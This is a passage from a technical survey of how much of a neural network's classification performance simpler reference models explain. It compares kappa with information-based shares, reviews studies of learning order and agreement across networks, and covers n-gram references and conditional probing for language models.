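| Kappa on correctness | Do the two classifiers err on the same images more often than their accuracies imply? |
| Explained share | How much of the network's information about the label is redundant for someone who has the linear reference's answers? |

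Kappa takes different values when it is computed on the predicted classes rather than on correctness. With balanced labels and evenly spread errors, each classifier predicts "animal" half the time, so the chance level is one half and kappa is $2A-1$. This gives 1, 0.25, 0 and 0.60 for the four networks. Kappa on predicted classes is zero for non-overlapping errors, where $I(F;L)$ is zero, whereas kappa on correctness is zero for unrelated errors, where $I(F;L|Y)$ is zero. The performance correlation is the difference between these two information quantities, so neither version of kappa can replace it. Studies that report kappa should specify which version they use.

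### More agreement can mean less explained

With balanced labels and evenly spread errors, the two accuracies and kappa determine the whole table of counts, and therefore the explained share. But the share does not always rise with kappa. For the 75% accurate reference and a 65% accurate network, the largest possible kappa is 0.76, which occurs when the network is never right where the reference is wrong. That network has an explained share of 0.33, while the noisy copy has a lower kappa of 0.53 but an explained share of 1.

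The reason is that this network's answers show when to trust the reference. The reference is always right when the two disagree, and right 72% of the time when they agree. The network therefore adds 0.044 bits to what the reference provides, two thirds of the 0.066 bits that the network carries alone. The noisy copy adds nothing because it disagrees with the reference at random.

Kappa also behaves differently during the first phase of training. Suppose a network gradually becomes a less noisy copy of the linear reference:

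| Network accuracy | Raw agreement | Kappa | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 62.5% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Someone who saw only the kappa column might conclude that the network starts out mostly non-linear. Using kappa before $T_0$ would require comparing it at each step with its value for a noisy copy of the same accuracy.

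Kappa and the information measures give different results in two extreme cases. A network that always gives the opposite answer to the reference is 25% accurate and has a kappa of −0.60, but its explained share is 1, because mutual information doesn't depend on which answer goes with which label. Networks trained on correct labels should rarely behave this way. In the second case, two classifiers always answer "animal" on a balanced task. They are right on the same half of the photographs, so their kappa is 1, but the explained share is undefined. This case is more realistic because it resembles the constant-answer stage at the start of training.

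Late in training, both measures have a low upper limit. A network with 95% accuracy can agree with a reference with 75% accuracy on at most 80% of images, which limits kappa to 0.27. The limit on the explained share is similar, at 0.26. So a fall in kappa is no better evidence of forgetting than a fall in the explained share.

Kappa can be estimated more precisely than the explained share when the linear signal is weak. For separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, with 10,000 test images and the overlap at $T_0$, the standard error of kappa is about 0.008, compared with about 0.04 for the explained share. For the example with 8,000 animal and object images, kappa is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.010. The bootstrap that resamples images for the performance correlation can also give an interval for kappa.

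Kappa can be low even when two classifiers nearly always agree, if almost all images fall in one cell of the table. For example, two classifiers that are each 99% accurate and agree on 98.5% of images have a kappa of 0.24. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, give this "prevalence problem" as a reason to avoid kappa. They also consider PABAK, a variant that replaces the chance level with one half. PABAK can be high even when classifiers agree only by chance. At the start of training on ten classes, two unrelated networks with 10% accuracy are both wrong on 81% of images and both right on 1%, which gives a PABAK of 0.64 and a kappa of 0.

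### Kappa for the published results

We can convert the published shares of Nakkiran and colleagues at $T_0$ into kappa, assuming balanced labels and evenly spread errors as before.

| Task | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance-corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Animals against objects | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| First five against last five | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Sinusoid | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.64 |

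Raw agreement is highest on MNIST, but only because both classifiers are accurate. Kappa ranks the tasks in nearly the same order as the chance-corrected share, with MNIST lowest. So the finding that networks resemble the linear reference far more than expected by chance doesn't depend on measuring success in bits. The resemblance looks looser under kappa, though, because values between 0.4 and 0.6 are hard to reconcile with "almost all".

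A simple formula connects the two scales for weak classifiers. Suppose both classifiers have accuracy $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and agree on a proportion $A$ of inputs.

1. Where they disagree, the label is a coin flip. Where they agree, they are right with probability $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/A$.
2. By the approximation used for the null share, each classifier alone carries $2\varepsilon^2/\ln 2$ bits, and the two together carry that amount divided by $A$.
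3. The performance correlation is the sum of the two separate amounts minus the joint amount. Dividing by the network's own information gives an explained share of $2 - 1/A$.
4. Since chance agreement is close to one half here, $\kappa$ is about $2A-1$, so

$$\text{explained share} \approx \frac{\kappa}{A}.$$

On the first five CIFAR-10 classes against the last five, this gives $0.59/0.80 = 0.74$, which matches the published share.

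Kappa also covers the case the NeurIPS reviewer asked about, in which a network first learns the examples that the linear classifier gets wrong. At 62.5% accuracy, such a network would have a raw agreement of 0.375 and a kappa of −0.43, compared with a kappa of +0.43 for the network that learns the linear part first.

### Examples that shallow models get right

A related approach splits the test set by whether a simpler model classifies each image correctly, then tracks the network's accuracy on both parts. *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?* (Mangalam and Prabhu, 2019) does this with a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which classifies an image by its similarity to selected training images. Both are much simpler than the networks, but neither is a linear reference, because their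 boundaries can be curved or broken.

| Dataset | Network |
|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional network with 2 layers |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121, with 121 layers |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ResNet-101, with 101 layers |

After every training step, Mangalam and Prabhu counted how many test images both models got right, how many only one got right, and how many neither did. From these counts they computed the ratio

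$$R = \frac{\text{network's accuracy on images the shallow model gets right}}{\text{network's accuracy on images the shallow model gets wrong}}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the errors are unrelated, as they are in a randomly initialized network. In every combination of dataset, network and shallow model, it rose to a sharp peak very early and then slowly fell. In some runs, it peaked before the network had been trained on a fifth of the training set. Even after hundreds of epochs, the ratio was still above 1, meaning that the networks were more often right on the images that the shallow model classified correctly than on the others.

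For comparison, the ratio is 4 for the noisy copy in the worked examples. For animals against objects, the published share at $T_0$ implies a ratio of about 3, since the network correctly classifies 90% of the images that the linear reference gets right and 30% of the others.

Mangalam and Prabhu contrast the peak with a ratio that rises steadily to its final value, which they say would mean that the network learns both groups concurrently. But concurrent learning can also produce a peak if the network learns one group faster. Suppose a network with ten classes starts at 10% accuracy on both groups and ends at 100%, and its error rate falls exponentially on both, but twice as fast on the shallow-learnable group. Accuracy on both groups improves from the first step, yet the ratio rises from 1 to about 1.5 and then returns to 1. The early timing of the observed peak is better evidence than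 its shape that the network learns the shallow-learnable images first.

The slow decline has a similar explanation, because the ratio must approach 1 as the network approaches perfect accuracy. The ratio stays above 1, which shows some lasting overlap. This is relevant to the claim that networks retain what they learn early, although images that are difficult for every model would also keep the ratio above 1.

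On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on MNIST, Mangalam and Prabhu found test images that the shallow model classified correctly and the fully trained network did not. They call these examples intriguing, but some must exist by chance. If a 95% accurate network and a 60% accurate shallow model made unrelated errors, 3% of the test images would be of this kind. The interesting quantity is how far the actual share falls below 3%.

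### TP-agreement and the accessibility score

The comparisons so far involve one network and one reference. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, instead compared many networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random weights. For $N$ networks trained for $e$ epochs, the TP-agreement ("true-positive agreement") of an example $x$ with label $y$ is

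$$\text{TPa}^e(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_i^e(x) = y\big],$$

where the term in brackets counts 1 if network $i$ is right and 0 if it isn't. It is the share of networks that classify this one example correctly.

The accessibility score of an example is its TP-agreement averaged over different lengths of training. Examples that all networks learn early score near 1, and examples that no network ever learns score 0. Hacohen and colleagues typically used seven lengths of training and trained a new set of networks from scratch for each.

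TP-agreement is directly related to kappa. Averaged over all examples, it equals the networks' mean accuracy $a$, so the average shows nothing about overlap. The spread does. If the networks are equally accurate and $\bar\kappa$ is the average kappa over all pairs of networks, the variance of TP-agreement across examples is

$$a(1-a)\left[\frac1N + \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\bar\kappa\right].$$

If 27 networks each have 50% accuracy and their errors are unrelated, the fraction of networks that classify an example correctly would have a standard deviation of 0.10 across examples, so most examples would score between 0.3 and 0.7. The standard deviation would be 0.39 if the average kappa between networks were 0.6, and 0.5 if the networks were identical, because every example would then score 0 or 1.

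Hacohen and colleagues trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Within a few epochs, the distribution of TP-agreement had two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. Further training moved examples from the lower peak to the upper one, with few in between. As a baseline, they simulated independent classifiers with the same accuracies, which gave a single bell-shaped peak that moved upwards. The two-peaked pattern appeared on both training and test images, and also in 100 recurrent networks that labelled programming questions with one of 20 tags.

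The result does not depend on all the networks seeing the same training data. Hacohen and colleagues divided the 60,000 clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST's training set into 60 parts of 1,000 and trained a set of networks on each part. The sets learned the same test images in almost the same order. The order also held when the optimizer, learning rate, batch size, starting weights or non-linear function changed. This partly makes up for Nakkiran and colleagues using only one training recipe for each curve, although a stable order need not be a linear-first order.

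The two-peaked shape early in training may come partly from differences between classes rather than between individual images. In a task with five kinds of small mammal, Hacohen and colleagues found that at first only images from two of the classes reached a TP-agreement of 1. If all networks begin by giving mostly the same two answers, images of those two classes score near 1 and the rest near 0, even if the networks can't yet distinguish individual images well.

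Hacohen and colleagues also report that networks rarely forget an example once they have learned it. This seems to conflict with the finding of Toneva and colleagues that networks forgot most CIFAR-10 training images at least once in five runs. But if different networks forget and relearn an image at different times, its TP-agreement changes little.

### Stronger and weaker architectures

Hacohen and colleagues compared architectures that learn at different speeds by matching them on accuracy. They combined 27 ResNet-50 networks into one classifier by majority vote, did the same with 22 AlexNet networks, an older and weaker architecture, and compared the two classifiers at points where they were equally accurate. The number of images that both got right grew with accuracy, while the number that only one got right stayed low. ResNet-50 kept improving after AlexNet had stopped, first learning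 the remaining images that AlexNet got right and then new ones. Majority voting averages out differences between individual networks, so two single networks would overlap less.

The accessibility scores correlate strongly across architectures:

| Comparison | Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets of ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
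| Two networks of the VGG type | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 |
| Two networks of the VGG type | CIFAR-100 | 0.78 |

These results would fit any fixed order of learning. The evidence on linearity comes from another experiment, in which Hacohen and colleagues removed every non-linear operation from a small convolutional network. The resulting network computes only weighted sums of the pixels, so it is a linear classifier trained in the same way as the full network. On the five small mammals, the linear version reached 43% test accuracy and the original 56%, compared with 20% for guessing.

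Early in training, the original network learned roughly the same images as the linear version, and it later learned images that the linear version never did. This supports the first claim of Nakkiran and colleagues without estimating information, and with five classes instead of two. The evidence is limited to one dataset with 2,500 training and 500 test images. Hacohen and colleagues show it as curves of counts and don't give a chance level for the overlap between the two kinds of network.

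The linear networks also agreed with one another more closely than the non-linear ones. Hacohen and colleagues measure how two-peaked a distribution is by its kurtosis minus its squared skewness minus 1. This is 0 when every example has one of two values, 0.8 for a flat distribution and 2 for a bell curve. The highest value during training was 0.06 for the linear networks and 0.22 for the non-linear ones. Closer agreement is expected between linear networks because linear classifiers trained on the same data tend towards the same solution.

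### Boosted linear classifiers learn in a different order

One result by Hacohen and colleagues seems to count against linear-first learning. They trained AdaBoost on CIFAR-10 pixels with up to 100 linear classifiers. AdaBoost adds classifiers one at a time, each concentrating on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by a weighted vote. The number of classifiers takes the place of training time. The networks also learned most of the examples that AdaBoost learned, but in a different order. The correlation between AdaBoost's accessibility scores and those of 100 convolutional networks was only 0.35.

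The conflict is weaker than it looks. First, AdaBoost is linear only while it consists of a single classifier. A vote among dozens of linear classifiers has a boundary made of many flat pieces, so most of AdaBoost's order reflects how a non-linear model grows. Second, Nakkiran and colleagues' claim only separates the images that one linear classifier gets right from the rest, and implies no order within either group.

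The correlation can be low even when the claim is true. Suppose that AdaBoost first learns the 75% of images that a linear classifier gets right, and that the network first learns the 75% that it gets right at $T_0$. Each then learns the remaining images, and the order within each group is random. If the two sets of early images overlap with a kappa of 0.60, as implied on animals against objects, the correlation between the two orders is 0.34. This shows only that a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with a substantial linear phase, not that the real orders arise in this way.

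In a second version of the experiment, AdaBoost received features from the last hidden layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet. AdaBoost's accuracy rose sharply and the correlation fell to 0.05. This version has little bearing on a claim about linear classifiers on pixels.

Hacohen and colleagues conclude from AdaBoost that the shared order in which networks learn images does not depend on the dataset alone. If some images were easy for every learner, AdaBoost would also have learned them early. This matters for the performance correlation because one objection to a high explained share is that any two reasonable classifiers make mistakes on the same difficult images. The AdaBoost result suggests that this overlap is not guaranteed, but a correlation between orders is too indirect to replace a non-linear control with matched accuracy.

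### Data without a shared order

Hacohen and colleagues also looked for data on which the shared order disappears. One artificial dataset contained small striped patches in twelve classes that differed in colour and angle. The networks learned the task, but the distribution of TP-agreement had a single peak for most of training.

In the other, each input was a list of 3,072 random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for one class and on 0.1 for the other. Here the order looked completely independent from one network to the next. Yet the task is linear. If every number has the shifted centre, the best possible classifier adds up the numbers and compares the total with a threshold, and it is right 99.7% of the time. Because this reference is nearly perfect, the explained share would be close to 1 for any network that had learned much of the task. Networks can therefore all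 be learning the linear rule while getting different examples right along the way. Neither a shared order nor a linear phase implies the other.

The evidence from random labels is disputed. Hacohen and colleagues gave the small-mammal images random labels and trained 100 networks until the networks had memorized every label. The distribution of TP-agreement kept a single peak, and they concluded that the shared learning order is associated with successful generalization.

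Pliushch and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a stricter measure. They divided the number of training images that all five networks classify correctly by the number that at least one does. They first confirmed that five copies of DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 agree well before they converge, and that agreement persists across batch sizes and among LeNet5, VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. When they repeated the training with random labels, accuracy and agreement rose more slowly, but the networks still agreed once accuracy began to increase.

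What agreement shows depends on the baseline. Pliushch and colleagues plot agreement against a lower bound, the smallest overlap that the accuracies allow. For five networks with 80% accuracy, the bound is zero, because their errors could cover the whole dataset without overlapping. Five networks with independent errors would all be right on 33% of images, so exceeding the bound is no evidence of a shared order. In an appendix, Pliushch and colleagues also use the product of the five accuracies, which is the agreement expected by chance, and report that agreement is higher than that too.

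Both groups may be right about what they observed. Suppose memorizing networks learn images in slightly similar orders, with an average kappa of 0.1. At 50% accuracy, TP-agreement could still follow a single bell-shaped curve, somewhat wider than if the networks were independent. All five networks would be right on about 7% of images, compared with 3% by chance. A test for two peaks would miss this overlap, but a measure of how often all the networks are right would detect it.

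Hacohen and colleagues' scores also suggest some overlap. For 100 independent, equally accurate networks, their measure of two-peakedness should be 1.98 at any accuracy. With random labels, its minimum over training was 1.07 on the training images and 1.35 on the test images. Some overlap is plausible because every network memorizes the same random labels, and an image that happens to get the same label as similar images should be easier to memorize. Computing the average kappa over pairs of networks for both set-ups would show how strong the overlap is.

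When labels are random, nothing can predict them, so the performance correlation measured on test images is zero no matter what the networks have in common. Of the measures discussed here, only agreement measures can detect networks memorizing examples in the same order.

Agreement measures can also compare networks on images that have no correct label. Hacohen and colleagues define an agreement score as the largest share of networks that give an image the same label, right or wrong. They applied it to the 27 ResNet-50 networks on images from outside ImageNet's classes. Agreement was always higher than random answers would produce, and it increased with the images' similarity to the training data. A similar test could compare a network at $T_0$ with the linear reference on unfamiliar images, where the two may no longer match.

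### Do networks learn simple images first?

Pliushch and colleagues suspected that properties of the images determine the order. For each epoch, they averaged four statistics over the training images that all five networks classified correctly: the number of segments, the total strength of the edges, the entropy of the pixel intensities, and the share of frequency components needed to reconstruct the image. They correlated each average with agreement across epochs.

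On Pascal, a collection of photographs that often contain several objects, the networks first learned images with low entropy and few segments. The correlation for entropy was 0.88. The networks were also early to learn images with large objects and images in which people find the objects quickly. On KTH-TIPS2b, a set of close-up photographs of materials, they instead first learned images with more edges and higher entropy. The same was true on ImageNet, but the effect was small. On CIFAR-10, the correlations were marginal.

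The size of these correlations is hard to interpret. As agreement approaches 100%, the images that all networks get right become the whole training set, so each average must approach the dataset average. Two curves that both move steadily in one direction have a high correlation almost automatically. The sign is more informative because it shows whether the images learned early had lower or higher values than typical ones. It differs between datasets.

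This is compatible with the claim that networks learn the linear part first, because a simple rule doesn't necessarily do better on simple images. A linear classifier can classify a cluttered photograph correctly because its average colour fits its class, and misclassify a plain one because its colour is unusual. The four statistics don't depend on the label, whereas the linear reference's correctness does and would be a more direct candidate for explaining the shared order on CIFAR-10. One could correlate accessibility scores with this correctness, or with the probability that the linear reference gives to the right class.

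## Replacing the linear classifier with richer reference models

A linear reference can account for only a short part of training on a task where linear classifiers do badly, such as separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore conjecture that the linear phase is only the first of several. They propose that there is a series of classifiers $G_1, G_2, \dots$ of growing complexity, and a series of increasing times $T_1, T_2, \dots$, such that

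$$\mu_Y(F_t;G_i) \approx \begin{cases} I(F_t;Y) & \text{for } t \le T_i \\ I(G_i;Y) & \text{for } t > T_i. \end{cases}$$

Each classifier explains all of the network's performance up to that classifier's time, and the network keeps the explained performance afterwards. When $G_1$ is a linear classifier, the formula gives the same two claims about linear learning.

A footnote says that the earlier classifiers explain each $G_i$, so one can condition on $G_i$ alone instead of on the whole series. Taken literally, this can't be right, because the earlier classifiers carry less information than $G_i$ and so can explain only part of it. The shortcut requires the reverse, that the earlier classifiers add no information about the label once $G_i$'s prediction is known, whether or not the network's prediction is also known.

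### The test with convolutional references

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture on distinguishing the first five classes from the last five, partly because various architectures performed about as well on this task as on all ten classes. They used an 18-layer ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. The graph covers 20,000 steps with batches of 128 images, or about 51 epochs.

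Nakkiran and colleagues used three smaller convolutional networks as references, modelled on the ResNet's first two, four and six layers. They trained these networks on the same images, but with the fully trained ResNet's predictions as labels. If the ResNet fits its training images by the end of training, this amounts to training on the true labels, so the circularity objection applies less to these references than to the linear reference for this task.

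The first two columns of figures in the table are the published shares, measured when the ResNet reaches each reference model's performance. The remaining columns are calculated from these shares, assuming balanced labels and evenly spread errors.

| Reference | Explained share | Null share | Chance-corrected share | Implied accuracy of the reference | Implied kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 73% | 0.44 |
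| 4 layers | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 78% | 0.45 |
| 6 layers | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 82% | 0.39 |

The implied accuracies may be off by about three points, as they were for two of the linear references.

All three reference models explain far more than a classifier with random errors would. But they leave 28% to 32% of the ResNet's information unexplained at a point where, under the conjecture, almost none should be. Calculated from the implied accuracies, the unexplained part grows from about 0.05 bits for two layers to 0.09 bits for six.

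Nakkiran and colleagues write that the phases are less distinct for the 4- and 6-layer references than for the 2-layer and linear ones. The raw shares don't show this, since the 2-layer reference has the lowest. The chance-corrected shares do, at least for six layers. They offer two reasons:

- Training a larger reference on the finished network's answers may not recover the simple classifier that best explains the network earlier on. In the extreme case, a reference with the ResNet's own architecture would still not reproduce the ResNet exactly.
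- The number of layers may be an imperfect stand-in for simplicity.

The first reason implies a ceiling below 1. One could estimate this ceiling the same way as for the linear reference, by separately training two copies of the 6-layer reference and measuring how much of the other's performance each one explains.

### Is the number of layers a scale of complexity?

In the published curves, each reference's $\mu$ follows the network's information for a while and then levels off, with deeper references levelling off higher. This ordering is not evidence for the conjecture. $\mu$ can't exceed $I(G_i;Y)$, so a more accurate reference has a higher limit whether or not it is more complex. Null classifiers with the three implied accuracies would produce a similar pattern. Against a network that ends at 92% accuracy, their curves would finish at about 0.11, 0.17 and 0.23 bits.

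The informative part of each curve is its height at $T_i$, where the network and the reference carry equal information. The explained share there is therefore also the fraction of its limit that $\mu$ has reached. For two layers this fraction is 0.68, compared with the 0.20 that a null classifier would reach.

Even this doesn't isolate complexity, because depth and accuracy rise together in the series. Many classifiers that are 82% accurate on photographs may get the same images right. A better control would be a complicated classifier of the same accuracy, such as an 18-layer network trained to the end on only a small part of the data. If it explained the ResNet at $T_3$ as well as the 6-layer reference does, the overlap would reflect which images are easy for convolutional networks to classify, not the depth of the reference. Under the conjecture, the simpler of two equally accurate references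 should explain more.

Adding layers also enlarges the patch of pixels from which the network combines information. With 3 by 3 filters and no pooling, the patch is 5 by 5 pixels for two layers, 9 by 9 for four, and 13 by 13 for six. The three references may therefore differ mainly in the size of the patterns they can detect. Width matters as well, since a wide 2-layer network can have more weights than a narrow 6-layer one.

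If the extra layers can pass their input through unchanged, the deeper architecture can represent every function that the shallower one can. In this sense adding layers does give a proper order, but it orders sets of functions, and the trained reference is a single function from its set. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the starting weights. They would like a measure that also implies generalization, and layer count does not imply it.

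### Simplifying the data instead of the model

Another approach keeps the network the same and simplifies its training data. The first moment of a class of images is its average image. The second moments describe how each pair of pixel values varies together, and higher moments involve three or more pixels. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) built artificial versions of CIFAR-10, called clones, that reproduce these statistics to different degrees. They trained the same network from the same starting weights on CIFAR-10 and on each clone, then tested each trained network on real CIFAR-10 images.

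| Training images | What they reproduce | Steps during which an 18-layer ResNet matches training on real images |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from one multivariate bell curve per class | mean and covariance of each class | about 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | the same, plus some higher-order structure | about 1,000 |
| cifar5m, images from a diffusion model labelled by a trained classifier | higher-order structure more accurately | about 2,000 |

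For the first 50 steps, the ResNet does no better when trained on real photographs than on coloured noise with the same averages and covariances. Refinetti and colleagues conjecture that any network trained on a classification task with SGD uses increasingly high-order statistics during training. They found this pattern in a two-layer network, two further convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. It also appeared, faster, in a ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet, which starts from learned features and so falls outside the guarantees of the theory of the linear phase.

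Refinetti and colleagues also write that the curves for cifar5m and real CIFAR-10 agree for almost the entire training, but the 2,000 steps they cite are less than 3% of the 200 epochs in their standard recipe.

The clones don't form a clean series beyond the covariance. Ideally, one clone would match the data's first three cumulants (moments with the contribution of lower orders removed) and set all higher ones to zero, the next would do the same with the first four, and so on. No such distributions exist, because a distribution's non-zero cumulants stop at order one, stop at order two, or continue indefinitely. The ordering of the clones also depends on the network. The two-layer network ended up more accurate on CIFAR-10 after training on the bell-curve clone than on the generative one, while the reverse was true for a small convolutional network.

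These results compare test accuracy, so they don't measure what share of one network's performance another explains. One could connect the two approaches by computing $\mu$ with the clone-trained network at step $t$ as the reference for the network trained on real images at step $t$. The two networks should start from different random weights, because shared initial weights could make their early answers similar for reasons unrelated to the data.

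Learning from simple statistics is also not the same as being linear. Suppose the input is one normally distributed number with mean zero in both classes and a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 3 in the other, so that the first two moments describe the task completely. A linear classifier, which has a single cut-off, is right at most 62% of the time, while a rule that checks whether the number lies within 1.57 of zero is right 74% of the time. A network that learned means and covariances first could therefore leave the linear phase before it used any higher-order statistic. A network can also stay linear while it moves on to higher-order statistics, as the perceptron trained on two rectangles does.

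### Testing a normal network on simplified images

Belrose and colleagues reverse this design by training networks on real images and testing them on simplified ones. The networks lose their early accuracy on the simplified images as training continues. If a network uses only statistics up to a given order, it should answer B when an image from class A is given the low-order statistics of class B, and it should be just as accurate when all higher-order structure is removed.

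For the first test, they also changed the covariances, using a formula that gives the images of one class another class's mean and covariance while moving them as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, assigned more than 40% of these edited images to the new class after about 1,000 training steps. Guessing would give 10%, and a network that ignored the edit would score well below that, because it would usually answer with the original class. The fair upper benchmark is the network's accuracy on real images at the same step, since even a network that relied only on means and covariances would make some mistakes.

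In the second test, accuracy on images that matched only the pixel-by-pixel statistics of the real data peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances. On some datasets, networks were briefly more accurate on artificial images with independent pixels than on real validation images. Model size had little effect on any of these curves. On MNIST, the later loss of accuracy was small, probably because images generated from means and covariances alone look like digits.

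Neither test gives a value of $\mu$, which depends only on the answers to ordinary test images.

### Word statistics as references for language models

A language model predicts the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. The simplest reference models for this task are n-gram models, which predict from counts of word sequences. A unigram model uses only how often each word occurs, a bigram model uses the preceding word, and a 5-gram model uses the preceding four.

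Belrose and colleagues prove that n-gram frequencies are the moments of text when each word is represented as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that word's place. The average of an entry is the word's frequency, and the average of the product of two entries at neighbouring positions is the frequency of that pair of words. So predicting from unigrams, then bigrams, then longer sequences is the equivalent, for text, of learning the mean first and the covariance next.

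They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, by generating text from n-gram models and measuring how well Pythia predicted it. On unigram and bigram text, the loss fell to a minimum between training steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. They attribute the second fall to the larger models inferring the statistics of the artificial text from its earlier part, though their evidence is correlational.

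This test measures the language model's distance from the reference in bits. No predictor can achieve an average loss below the entropy of the generated text, which is 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams. The excess over that minimum is zero only when the language model's predictions equal those of the n-gram model. But the test uses text generated by the reference, so it doesn't show how much of the model's success on real text the reference accounts for.

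Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, used real sentences. They examined 1,418 model instances from 14 million to 12 billion weights, including transformers and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint they recorded the log-probability the model gave to each actual word in about 78,000 contexts, and fitted a linear regression with three predictors:

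- the word's unigram log-probability
- its 5-gram log-probability
- the similarity in meaning between the word and its context, computed from separate word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meanings)

$R^2$ measures the share of the variance in the model's log-probabilities that the regression reproduces. It peaked early, at 0.86 to 0.98 depending on the model, when word frequency had the most influence. It then fell sharply and levelled off, but after that it never dropped below 0.5, even for the largest models. The headline figure of 98% is the peak for the best-fitted model. The fit was nearly identical on about 39,000 words held out of the regression.

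In every model, the weight on word frequency rose first, then fell as the weight on 5-grams rose, and finally both settled. In a separate analysis, the correlation with n-grams of length one to five peaked later for longer n-grams. Larger models moved further away from word frequency than smaller ones. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that smaller models have less capacity and rely more on simple statistics.

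This looks like the staircase in the conjecture, but "explained" means something different here in at least three ways. $R^2$ measures how well the heuristics reproduce the model's output, not how well the model performs. If a model gives common words too much probability, and word frequency predicts this mistake, the mistake raises $R^2$. In this respect $R^2$ resembles $I(F;L)$ more than $\mu$. $R^2$ also does not depend on scale. A model whose log-probabilities are half those of the unigram model, plus a constant, has an $R^2$ of 1 although it spreads its probability too evenly. Finally, Michaelov and colleagues refit the regression at every checkpoint, so the reference changes during training, whereas $L$ stays fixed.

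They also cite a 2024 study by Nguyen, which measures something closer to raw agreement. Nguyen found that a rule built from n-gram statistics could match a model's top prediction 68% to 79% of the time, depending on the dataset and on how one selects the best rule for each prediction. This selection makes the estimate favourable.

### Usable information beyond a baseline

The performance correlation needs a table of counts that no test set could fill for next-word prediction, where the vocabulary has tens of thousands of words. Keeping only the top word of each probabilistic prediction would also discard most of what the model has learned.

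Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a kind of information that avoids the table. One first chooses a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers that output probabilities. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|X).$$

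Here $f[x](y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true answer $y$ after seeing $x$. The family must include predictors that ignore the input, so that usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

Processing an input can increase the information that a restricted family of predictors can extract from it. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the topic, but a predictor that can't decrypt can use only the plain text. Hidden layers help linear probes in the same way.

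For linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the target. This connects the definition to the regressions on language models, where the target is the model's own log-probability rather than the correct word.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to information beyond a baseline $B$:

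$$I_{\mathcal V}(F\to Y|B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y|B,F).$$

They use it to study hidden layers, which take the place of $F$. To estimate it, one trains a probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the layer together, then subtracts the losses. The more common method trains one probe on the layer and one on the baseline, and compares how well they do. That comparison can miss what the layer adds. The four imaginary networks from the worked examples show the difference, with the linear reference as the baseline and ordinary information in bits:

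| Network | Simple difference, $I(F;Y)-I(L;Y)$ | Information beyond the reference, $I(F;Y\mid L)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated errors | 0 | 0.143 |
| Non-overlapping errors | 0 | 0.311 |
| Noisy copy | −0.123 | 0 |

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to ELMo and RoBERTa, two language models, with the models' initial word embeddings as the baseline. These embeddings represent each word without its context. The probes were linear, followed by a conversion to probabilities. For ELMo's two later layers, they report these values in bits:

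| Property to predict | Simple difference, layer 1 | Simple difference, layer 2 | Beyond the baseline, layer 1 | Beyond the baseline, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 classes) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

Layer 2 appears clearly worse than layer 1 at encoding parts of speech when measured by the simple difference. Conditioning on the baseline halves the gap, so half of the decline is a loss of information already available from the word itself. In RoBERTa too, part-of-speech information not available from the embeddings lasted into deeper layers than the simple difference suggested.

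Subtracting the simple difference from the conditional value gives $I_{\mathcal V}(B\to Y|F)$, the information in the baseline that the layer has lost. This is the counterpart of $I(L;Y|F)$. For parts of speech it is 0.02 bits at layer 1 and 0.04 at layer 2. In theory it can't be negative, but for sentiment at layer 1 it is −0.01. These estimates therefore have errors of about 0.01 bits, and the 0.02 is not much larger than that.

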